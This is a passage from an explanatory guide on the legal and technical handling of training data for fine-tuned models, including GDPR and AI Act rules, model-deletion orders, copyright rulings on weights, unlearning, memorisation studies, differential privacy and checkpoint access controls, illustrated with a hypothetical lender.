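The lawyer should establish whether the contract covers training and whether the firm may use the resulting model commercially. The lawyer should also check whether the firm may send the data to an outside company that rents out computing power, and whether it must delete the data when the contract ends and what then happens to the model. Older contracts rarely mention models, so the safest course is to ask the supplier for a written amendment. A downloaded dataset usually comes with a licence instead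 of a contract. Licences often disappear between datasets and models, which is a good reason to read the original text.

### Personal data and lawful basis

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for any processing of personal data, which includes copying the records, cleaning them and training on them. Article 6 lists six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
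- a legal obligation
- protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests outweigh them

A public hospital will usually rely on the public-interest basis. For a private company, legitimate interests is often the only realistic choice. A contract is a poor basis because a bank needs a customer's income to decide on her loan but does not need to train a model on it to serve her. Consent is possible, but she can withdraw it at any time, and her data's influence is hard to remove from millions of weights.

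To rely on legitimate interests, a firm has to identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the effect on the people concerned. If a model would work equally well without names and account numbers, the firm does not need them. People also have a right to object, which is much easier to honour before training than after.

Article 9 adds a stricter rule for special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Legitimate interests alone is not enough, and the firm needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that data revealing such a fact indirectly can also fall under the rule, so a bank statement that shows a monthly payment to a union could count.

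The GDPR still applies to records with the names removed if someone can link them to a person using a key or other information, because such records are only pseudonymised. Records can also be confidential without being personal. For example, a client's right to secrecy covers its law firm's memo on a company merger even if the memo names no individual.

### Purpose limitation

Even with a lawful basis, an organisation must comply with the purpose limitation in Article 5 of the GDPR. It must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Most data for fine-tuning come from ordinary business, such as treating patients or granting loans, and few people who collected them ten years ago expected them to be used for language models.

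A new purpose can still be lawful if it is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five considerations:

- how closely the two purposes are linked
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they fall into a special category
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

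The regulation does not assign these weights, so two competent lawyers can disagree. If the new purpose passes, the organisation must normally tell people about it before it starts. Scientific research gets more generous treatment, since the GDPR does not regard it as incompatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. (Britain has its own version of the GDPR with similar principles.)

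### Foresight

Foresight, a British health project, shows that the purpose question can be hard to settle even when the data never leave a secure system. Its model predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as de-identified records of about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types between November 2018 and December 2023. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built the model under a data-sharing agreement between NHS England and a consortium that the British Heart Foundation brought together.

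In May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee had not known that general practitioners' data, which NHS England had collected for Covid-19 research, were being used to train an AI model. The committee wanted NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, that it would pause the project while its data protection officer conducted a review.

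NHS England has a reasonable case. It says the project went through rigorous approval involving members of the public, and that the model was meant to help predict health outcomes after the pandemic. Predicting those outcomes is arguably Covid-19 research.

A model can have uses beyond the project it was built for. An ordinary study of Covid-19 and heart disease produces findings only on that subject, but Foresight learned from admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions of every kind, so the same weights could predict events that have nothing to do with the pandemic. NHS England lists expanding "use cases beyond COVID-19-related research" among the next steps, which suggests that the existing permission did not go that far. The dispute is over whether a permission limited to Covid-19 covers creating a general tool if researchers use it only for Covid-19. A lawyer could defend either answer,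 but doctors who had shared their patients' records for an emergency could fairly say that someone should have asked them.

The review's outcome does not appear to be public. NHS England's page, last edited on 14 July 2025, lists the project as paused. The ICO's log of information requests records that someone asked for the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and that the ICO withheld part of the information (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). This suggests the two bodies had discussed the project, but the entry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

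Foresight's relation to Meta's Llama 2 is also unclear. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reports that the project used Llama 2, but NHS England's description does not mention it. The researchers could have fine-tuned Llama 2's trained weights, or they could have borrowed its design and trained new weights on medical events. Only the first method would make Foresight a fine-tuned model in the strict sense. The researchers have used more than one approach. *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (2024) says that Foresight 1 learned from patient timelines alone, with no prior medical knowledge, and presents Foresight 2 as a large language model. The national model learned from coded events, with doctors' notes planned for later, which is consistent with either method. The permission problem is the same in both cases because it concerns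 the patients' data.

### Whether the data represent the people judged

A lawful dataset can still produce an unfair model. Article 10 of the AI Act addresses this in high-risk systems by requiring training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, so records from one country may be inadequate for customers in another.

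The article also requires the provider to document where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The technical file must therefore include that purpose, where a market authority can see it. The provider must also explain how it labelled and cleaned the data, state its assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps.

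Whether a dataset is representative enough depends partly on arithmetic. The lender set aside 20,000 files for testing, and its model disagreed with the loan officers on 12% of them. The usual margin of error for such a rate is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate of disagreement and n is the number of files. For the whole test set, the margin is about 0.45 percentage points. But suppose only 1% of the files, or 200, come from people who moved to the country within the last two years. If the rate for these files is also 12%, the margin is 4.5 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 16.5%. The lender would need about 1,000 such files to reduce the margin to two points. If it expects many recent arrivals among its future customers, it should find more of their files or restrict what the model may decide about them.

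More files would not cure a bias against recent arrivals in the loan officers' own decisions, which the model learns to imitate.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, someone has to know which applicants belong to which group. Most European lenders do not record this, and Article 9 of the GDPR makes it hard to start. (Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can usually test for those with data it already holds.)

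The original AI Act contained a narrow way out. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick explains that the 2026 amendments extend the permission to AI models and systems more generally. The processing must still be strictly necessary, and the firm must:

- consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first
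- pseudonymise the sensitive data
- control who can see them
- limit any sharing with others
- delete them promptly

A lender might ask a group of past applicants to volunteer their ethnic origin. A small team would store the answers under code numbers, separately from the loan system. It would then compare the model's refusal rates for similar applicants of different ethnic origins, and delete the answers once it had corrected any bias. The permission covers that comparison, but does not allow the lender to give the model each applicant's ethnic origin as a factor in credit decisions.

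The change seems sensible, because bias can enter a model long before the model is put to a high-risk use, and a developer that finds it early can spare every later user its effects. But more firms may now hold lists of people's ethnic origin or health conditions, which could leak. As Orrick points out, the new permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must still examine their data under Article 10.

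### Text that another model wrote

Firms often use one model to prepare training data for another. A commercial chatbot might write sample answers, shorten long documents or explain old decisions. The supplier's terms then matter, even if nobody owns copyright in the output.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta has allowed this, provided that any resulting model the user distributes has a name beginning with "Llama". A reviewer therefore needs to know who supplied the text, which model version generated it, and when.

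A credit model probably does not compete with a general chatbot, but that depends on the exact wording of the terms, and a ban on training any other model would cover it. As contracts, these terms mainly bind those who accepted them. A firm that downloads a public dataset of chatbot answers may never have agreed to the chatbot's terms. The person who made the dataset probably did agree to them, and may have had no right to offer it for commercial use. For example, the answers in Alpaca, the instruction collection from the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from an OpenAI model, and the collection's creators released it for non-commercial use only.

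### American rules on health and credit data

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's purpose limitation, so the review depends on the sector.

The main law for health records is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which lets hospitals and insurers use identifiable records for treatment, payment and their own operations. Most other uses need the patient's authorisation, though a review board can waive this for research. HIPAA does not restrict properly de-identified records, which must either have 18 kinds of identifier removed or be certified by an expert as carrying a very small risk of identification. A software company that handles records for a hospital may use them only as its contract with the hospital allows, and needs permission in that contract even to de-identify them for its own training.

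The Fair Credit Reporting Act lists the purposes for which a firm may obtain someone's credit report, such as deciding on a loan. Training a model is not explicitly listed, so a lender should check that it had a permitted purpose when it obtained each report and that its contract with the credit bureau allows training. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act limits how financial firms share customers' private information with outsiders and how recipients may reuse it. American rules on bias testing can be stricter than the new European permission. With a few exceptions, including mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race or religion, and many estimate race from surnames and addresses to check for discrimination.

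### The lender's loan files

The hypothetical lender owns its loan system but not the rights to everything in a file, so the lawyers review each part of the file separately.

| Part of the file | What the lawyers find | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | The privacy notice mentions assessing applications, but not training | Assesses whether training is compatible, then notifies customers |
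| Credit bureau report | The contract allows use for individual lending decisions only | Removes the report and keeps its own record of late payments |
| Bank statements | Some show payments to churches, unions and clinics | Keeps monthly totals of income and spending |
| Loan officer's notes | Some mention illness or family disputes | Removes the notes and keeps the decision |
| Summaries of long files | A commercial chatbot wrote them, under terms that restrict training | Has staff rewrite them |

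The bureau report raises the same problem as the headnotes in *Ross*. Credit bureaus sell their own credit scores. If the lender trained on their reports and then stopped buying the scores, it would have used a supplier's product to replace that supplier. American fair use law would not govern the dispute, but a European court could still enforce the contract. The reports are probably among the best predictors of default, so rather than leave them out, the lender could pay the bureau for a wider licence. Its lawyers should ask for one before training starts.

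The bank statements also need attention because the EU's new consumer credit directive, which took effect in November 2026, forbids lenders from using special-category data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. A lender whose model had learned to draw conclusions from payments to a clinic could break that rule with each new application.

The lender relies on legitimate interests as its lawful basis. Its argument on purpose is fairly good, because it collected the data to make lending decisions and will use them to train a model that makes recommendations about lending decisions. But someone who applied in 2015 would hardly have expected this use, and financial records are private even when they are not special category data. Pseudonymising the files helps, as does deleting those that are too old to keep. Usefulness for training does not make it lawful to hold a file that the lender should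 have destroyed in 2022. The 431,000 files in the provenance record are the ones left after that deletion.

The legal department therefore approves version 4 of the dataset only for a model that assesses consumer loans, and writes that limit into the approval. If the marketing department later wants to fine-tune a model on the same files to find customers who might accept a more expensive loan, the link to the original purpose is weaker and the likely harm to customers is greater. The lawyers would have to assess that use from the beginning and might well refuse it.

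## What happens to a model when its training data turn out to be unlawful?

Legal reviewers can approve data that they should have rejected. If someone notices the mistake before training, the firm can remove the records. After training, deleting the records does not change the model's weights.

A regulator or court can order the firm to stop using the data, retrain the model without them, or delete the model. It can also make the firm pay a fine or damages. The choice depends on which law the firm broke, whether the weights still contain the data, and how much it would cost to rebuild the model.

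### Deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to delete models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, an older remedy in which a wrongdoer gives up its profits. Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data.

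Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled with the FTC in 2021. According to the FTC, the company had turned on face recognition automatically for most users and had kept photos it promised to delete when people closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos. It also gave the company ninety days to delete any models and algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the improperly collected user data.

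In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled FTC allegations that their weight-loss app for children had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. They agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2023, after the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, the FTC required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

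The phrase "in whole or in part" makes the Everalbum order very strict. Read literally, it would require the company to delete a model even if only 3% of its training data were unlawful, along with any later model the company fine-tuned from it.

The FTC now seems less keen on deletion orders. Ben Wiseman, an FTC official, once called them a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy (IAPP, *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy*). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford (2026), *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*), though he also said that all options remained on the table (Law360). In December 2025 the Commission had set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, saying that the case unduly burdened AI innovation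 (Ensor and Feldman (2026), *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The Rytr order did not concern unlawful training data, so that decision is better evidence of the Commission's general attitude than of its view of deletion orders. A company that trains on improperly collected data still risks a deletion order, but the risk is probably smaller than it was in 2023.

### The European regulators' three scenarios

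In Europe, national data protection regulators decide each case, with guidance from their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers models whose developers had no lawful basis for using personal data. A regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If the developer can't erase only that part, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as this is proportionate.

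To judge whether a measure is proportionate, the regulator may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

The consequences for later use depend largely on whether the model is anonymous. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it about people in the training set is insignificant, both through direct extraction and through ordinary queries. The opinion then distinguishes three scenarios.

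| Scenario | Who uses the model | Does it still hold personal data? | Effect of the original breach on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm that trained it | Yes | The regulator decides case by case, and the breach weighs against a firm that relies on legitimate interests |
| 2 | Another firm | Yes | The regulator also considers what that firm checked before it adopted the model |
| 3 | Either firm | No | The breach should not affect the lawfulness of using the model |

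Under Scenario 3, a developer could benefit from training a model unlawfully and then making it anonymous. But regulators can still penalise the training, and the EDPB warns that merely asserting anonymity is not enough. A failed attempt to extract data does not prove anonymity either.

### What an adopting firm must have checked

The hypothetical lender could find itself in scenario 2 because it uses a base model that another company trained. Under the GDPR it must be able to demonstrate that its own processing is lawful, so it cannot leave the whole question to the developer. The EDPB expects an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The firm should consider:

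- where the training data came from
- whether any of them came from a personal data breach
- whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law in training the model

A public ruling matters most, because the firm can hardly claim not to know about it. How thorough the assessment must be depends partly on the risk to the people whose data went into the model. The lender's tool returns only a loan recommendation, and staff cannot type their own requests, so it would be hard to use the tool to find out about a stranger. A bank that gave customers the same model as a chatbot would need to investigate further.

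The EDPB also gives weight to filters and access limits that the adopting firm cannot get around. These help less with open-weight models, since anyone who holds the weights can usually remove the filters. The lender also cannot rely on the AI Act's declaration of conformity, in which the provider of a high-risk system states that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive, and in this case the lender would be signing it itself.

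The lender should keep a dated file with the developer's public training summary, the developer's answers to its questions, and the results of a search for rulings against the developer, which it should repeat periodically. If a developer has to erase personal data, the GDPR may require it to notify the firms that received the data, but a developer that offers its model for public download may not know who those firms are.

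### Do the weights contain a copy of a work?

Copyright law raises a similar question about what remains in a model. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerned the copying of training material, but two European courts have ruled on whether the trained model is itself a copy, and they reached opposite conclusions a week apart.

The photo agency Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), which the High Court decided on 4 November. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself but still argued that Stability had imported or distributed an "infringing copy" in Britain. That claim requires that the company knew or had reason to believe the article was an infringing copy, as Popple and Acton (2026) explain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible article can be an infringing copy. But she held that exposing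 the model's weights to infringing copies during training did not make it one, because the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" (quoted by DWF (2025)).

On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for the refrain of a named song. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. The court found that they were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that exactly how memorisation works was irrelevant.

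The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI could not rely on the European exception for text and data mining. In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, Meese (2025) reports that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to training the model itself. According to TechnoLlama, the court granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages to be decided later.

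The Decoder describes the two rulings as directly contradictory. They are hard to reconcile on the legal status of weights, but the evidence also differed. The London judgment concerned a model that, as the judge put it, "never contains or stores those copies" (Barry Sookman (2025)), whereas the Munich judges had seen a model reproduce the works in its output. An English court might take a different view of a language model that could do the same.

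Neither ruling is settled law. The European Audiovisual Observatory said that the OpenAI judgment was not yet final and that an appeal was very likely. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was "both novel and important". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*), but does not appear to have given judgment.

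In 2026 the Munich court took the same view in a second case. It held that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright in several ways, including through memorisation in its model (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail of the original. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

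These appeals matter to a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on a publisher's medical handbook. If the model can reproduce the handbook, every copy of the checkpoint in Germany, including backups, could be an infringing copy under the Munich court's reasoning. *Getty* also matters to a British firm that downloads open weights. If the Court of Appeal reverses the decision, the firm could itself be an importer, though it would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy.

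### Why unlearning is not proof of deletion

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples without training the model again. *QUAIL* (2026) describes a simple method called gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training:

training: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ

unlearning: θ ← θ + η∇ℓ

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ is its prediction error on the examples, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. Unlearning raises the error, which training had lowered, until the model no longer gives the old answers. The developer also has to preserve the model's other abilities, which favours small changes to the weights.

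The small changes that unlearning makes to a model's weights can vanish when a firm compresses the model to run it more cheaply. This compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.400 to 0.393. A 4-bit format has 16 values, and if these are 0.1 apart, both numbers will usually round to the same one. The compressed model then behaves as if unlearning had never changed that weight. An 8-bit format has 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the change survives.

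Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits brought back forgotten content even in models that had passed deletion checks at full precision. No method combined strong forgetting with good general performance and resistance to 4-bit compression. They propose a training method that accounts for the rounding that compression introduces, which may help with this weakness.

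*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that testers recovered far more supposedly forgotten personal information by changing how they selected words from the model's predictions than by compressing the model. This kind of test requires access to the weights.

A fair test also needs controls, since compression or further training can change a model's answers on any subject. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, counts recovered answers as evidence only if answers to comparable control questions have not changed by a similar amount. In another of its tests, the unlearned model and a model that never saw the data both train on related material. If the unlearned model regains the missing knowledge consistently faster, some of it probably remained.

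*QUAIL* likewise measures success against a model trained from scratch without the disputed data. But a firm that can train that model could use it instead of the unlearned one. Unlearning is therefore most attractive for very large models, but their developers cannot easily check whether it has worked. Unlearning may still be worth using as a temporary measure, because it makes the data harder to extract. The EDPB includes techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among possible mitigating measures, which seems about right.

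### The lender's 12,000 files

Suppose that in May 2028 the hypothetical lender discovers that 12,000 of its 400,000 training files came from a broker that had no lawful basis for sharing them. The dataset entry in the provenance record shows that the files first appeared in version 4, and the lineage then shows which models were trained on them.

| Model file | Connection with the 12,000 files | What the lender does |
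|---|---|---|
| Example-8B-Instruct, the base model | None | Keeps it |
| Pilot model trained on version 3 | None | Keeps it |
| 18 checkpoints saved during the CR-1.0 training run | Trained on version 4 | Deletes them |
| CR-1.0 | Trained on version 4 | Withdraws and replaces it |
| Compressed copy of CR-1.0 | Made from CR-1.0 | Deletes it |
| Experimental car-loan model | Fine-tuned from CR-1.0 | Deletes it, or trains it again from a clean model |

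The lender cannot salvage an early checkpoint from the CR-1.0 run. The files make up 3% of the data, so a random batch of 64 contains about two of them on average. The chance that the first ten of the run's 18,750 batches contained none is 0.97⁶⁴⁰, or about 3 in a billion.

The lender must therefore go back to the base model and fine-tune it on the other 388,000 files. It should also check the 20,000 test files, which could contain about 600 from the same broker if they were a random sample. The time needed for the original run is its training compute divided by the speed of the processor, here 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

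- Fine-tuning: (2.88 × 10¹⁹) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours
- Base model: (7.2 × 10²³) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.8 billion seconds, or 500,000 hours

Fine-tuning without the 12,000 files would take slightly less time, about 19.4 hours. If a processor costs €3 an hour to rent, the lender would pay about €60, while the base model's developer would pay €1.5 million to start again. Staff time and new tests would cost the lender much more than the computing, but it would have to pay for those with any replacement model.

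A regulator may weigh financial feasibility, among other things, and the lender would struggle to argue that 20 hours of computing is disproportionate when the files contain 12,000 people's financial records. Withdrawing CR-1.0 and retraining without the files is a reasonable remedy even if the files had little effect on its recommendations. Unlearning would save almost nothing, and the lender could not prove that it had worked.

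The case for retraining the base model because of the same files would be much weaker. At 500 tokens each, they would total 6 million tokens, or one part in 2.5 million of the base model's training data. A regulator might reasonably prefer a fine, a filter on the model's output and an order to leave the files out of the next version. But if people could easily extract the records from the model, their small share of the training data would be a poor reason to keep the model in use.

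The lender may have a legitimate reason to keep one locked copy of CR-1.0, since an applicant might challenge a decision that the model influenced. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims. The lender should agree with the regulator on whether to delete or keep the model before doing either.

### When the defect is in the base model

Retraining works for the lender because the unlawful files entered during its own fine-tuning. If the developer had trained the base model on unlawfully obtained records, every fine-tune would start from weights those records had already influenced, and repeating the lender's 20-hour run would not remove their influence. The lender does not have the developer's 15 trillion tokens of training data, so it could not rebuild the base model even if it had the money.

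The lender could wait for the developer to release a corrected version, or move to another base model. Moving to a model of the same size would take about another 20 processor-hours, plus the tests. The lender should therefore keep its cleaned data and training code in a form that works with more than one base model.

A deletion order against the developer would not remove the copies that other firms had already downloaded. The lender's copy would still work, but the lender could no longer plausibly claim not to know how the developer had trained the model, and under scenario 2 a regulator could hold that against the lender.

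## Who should have access to the checkpoints, and how is access controlled?

Almost nobody at the hypothetical lender needs a copy of CR-1.0. Loan officers need its recommendations, testers need to send it prompts, and the head of credit risk needs the test results. A server can provide all of this without giving anyone the model file. Anyone with the file can run the model on any prompt, read the probability of every possible next token, train the model further, and make copies that the lender can't trace.

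Access controls guard against four failures:

- Someone recovers customers' details from the weights.
- Someone steals the file, and with it whatever the model has memorised.
- Someone deploys a version that nobody approved, often by accident.
- Someone alters the weights, for instance so that the model favours certain applicants.

Signing helps with the last two. The effort the lender should put into preventing the first two depends on how much the model has memorised.

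### How much fine-tuned models memorise

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues at Yale fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records to suggest diagnoses. They then gave each model the opening of a training record and checked whether its continuation matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. The table shows the results for Llama-3-Instruct-8B.

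| Length of the opening | Match before fine-tuning | Match after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The 7.24% in the last row is probably mostly standard hospital phrasing, which a model can predict without having seen the record, and some of the 28.17% must be too. But the fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information in 10,000 outputs (2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations). The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, as well as 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of alcohol abuse. A hospital that relies on similar software to clean its training data would probably miss some too.

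The Yale team deliberately used records that still contained identifiers, and an outsider would rarely have the first 500 tokens of a patient's file. But the team did not try to extract as much as possible, so a determined attacker might recover more.

Two other studies found much less. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 German discharge summaries and a model with 1 billion parameters. Given the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name, the model completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one after. When it was also given the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but they covered only 15 different names both times.

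Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small model from scratch on the coded histories of 228,508 patients. They prompted it with just enough of a history to identify one patient, and counted how often it predicted depression. It did so in 16.4% of continuations for patients with depression whose records were in the training data, and in 16.8% for similar patients whose records were not, so its predictions revealed nothing specific to the patients it was trained on.

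They also gave each patient a random label, A or B, which a model could predict only by memorising it. A model trained on these labels recovered them slightly better than chance at its best checkpoint, with an AUC of 0.549. A second model, deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, recovered them almost perfectly. A hospital that fine-tunes with many passes over a few hundred records is closer to the second case. Free text also gives a model more unusual material to memorise than diagnosis codes do.

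There is little evidence from finance. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 synthetic financial documents, and it then completed 3,601 names correctly. The base model had completed 3,402, so most of the names could be guessed from the context. Because the documents were synthetic, the result is weak evidence about real customers.

### Repeated data, adapters and long training

Repeating a record in the training data can make a large difference to how often a model reproduces it. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, mixed real medical records into a set of medical questions and answers, with 30% of the records copied ten times. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using adapters of different ranks. The rank is the narrow dimension of an adapter's two matrices, and a higher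 rank means more trainable parameters. They prompted the model with part of a record and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

| Adapter rank | Records that appeared once | Records that appeared ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% |

The model's accuracy on medical questions stayed between 51% and 54% at every rank, so a low rank greatly reduced memorisation with little loss of accuracy.

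Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reported that adapters memorised almost nothing, even with each document repeated 20 times. Under full fine-tuning, more than half of the smallest model's outputs paraphrased its training data. But the comparison used GPT-2 models, which are small and old, and adapters of rank 16. Bossy and colleagues suspect that adapters memorise more in larger models. Bossy and colleagues' results at rank 16 are also close to zero, so the two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to.

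Szep and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. This is probably because their names recurred in different documents, whereas Bossy's team repeated whole records. Before training, a lender should therefore look for duplicate files, such as those of a customer who applied five times with the same details.

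Long training also increases memorisation. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on student essays, medical cases and synthetic job applications. Memorisation kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long as it took to reach the best score on held-out data. It was also greater with small datasets and high learning rates. Stopping at the best score reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. Li, Qian and colleagues saw it rise by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy was still improving.

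The lender reduced the risk by training for only three passes and by removing the officers' notes and credit reports from the files first. But it trained all the weights, which seems riskier than training a small adapter. Until leakage tests show otherwise, it should keep CR-1.0 as confidential as the loan files.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Suppose D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and A is the training procedure. The guarantee is that for every set S of possible models:

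P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record has little effect on which model training produces. The δ is a small allowance for the guarantee failing, often 1 in 100,000. To provide the guarantee, the training program limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise. With ε = 6, a common choice, one record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, or about 403, apart from δ. The formal guarantee is therefore loose, even if attacks fail in practice.

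The noise added for differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The F1 score, which is 1 if a model assigns every correct code and no wrong ones, was 0.52 for ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter and 0.33 for the best method with differential privacy. An attack that guessed whether a note had been in the training data had an AUC of about 0.57 against the ordinary model and 0.5, no better than chance, against the private ones. A few people can be at high risk even when the average risk is low, so the protection may justify more lost accuracy than this small difference suggests. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack barely beat chance overall but was almost always right about some patients.

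Other studies report smaller losses, though some of these matter in high-risk work. *PrivMedChat* (2026) found no significant loss on two measures of text quality in a medical chatbot, but the private models leaned towards the most common answer when tested on medical questions. A credit model with that flaw might approve nearly everyone. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuned models on writing encyclopedia articles about AI. The share of correct claims was 37.7% with ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, though the drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant.

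The benefit of differential privacy also varies by dataset. On the synthetic financial documents, Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy with ε = 6 cut accuracy from 87% to 75% but reduced the number of correct names only from 3,601 to 3,563. On the discharge summaries, performance hardly changed, and the average number of names from anywhere in the dataset that appeared in the model's output fell from 1,562 to 327.

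The lender would probably gain more from removing duplicates and restricting access to the file than from differential privacy. That method makes more sense for a hospital that wants to publish its model, because the hospital can't restrict access afterwards.

### Controls on the file

The lender's main control is a registry, a single store for the model files it may deploy. Each entry lists the file's hash, signature and approved use. Production servers load models only from the registry, so an unregistered file on an engineer's laptop can't be used to assess applicants.

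Training, approval and deployment should be separate roles held by different people. If the engineer who trains a model can also approve it, one dishonest or careless person can put an altered version into service.

Access to a checkpoint should expire after a set period. An engineer requests a particular checkpoint for a stated purpose and gets access for, say, five days. Permanent permissions tend to accumulate as people change jobs, until many people have access that nobody can explain.

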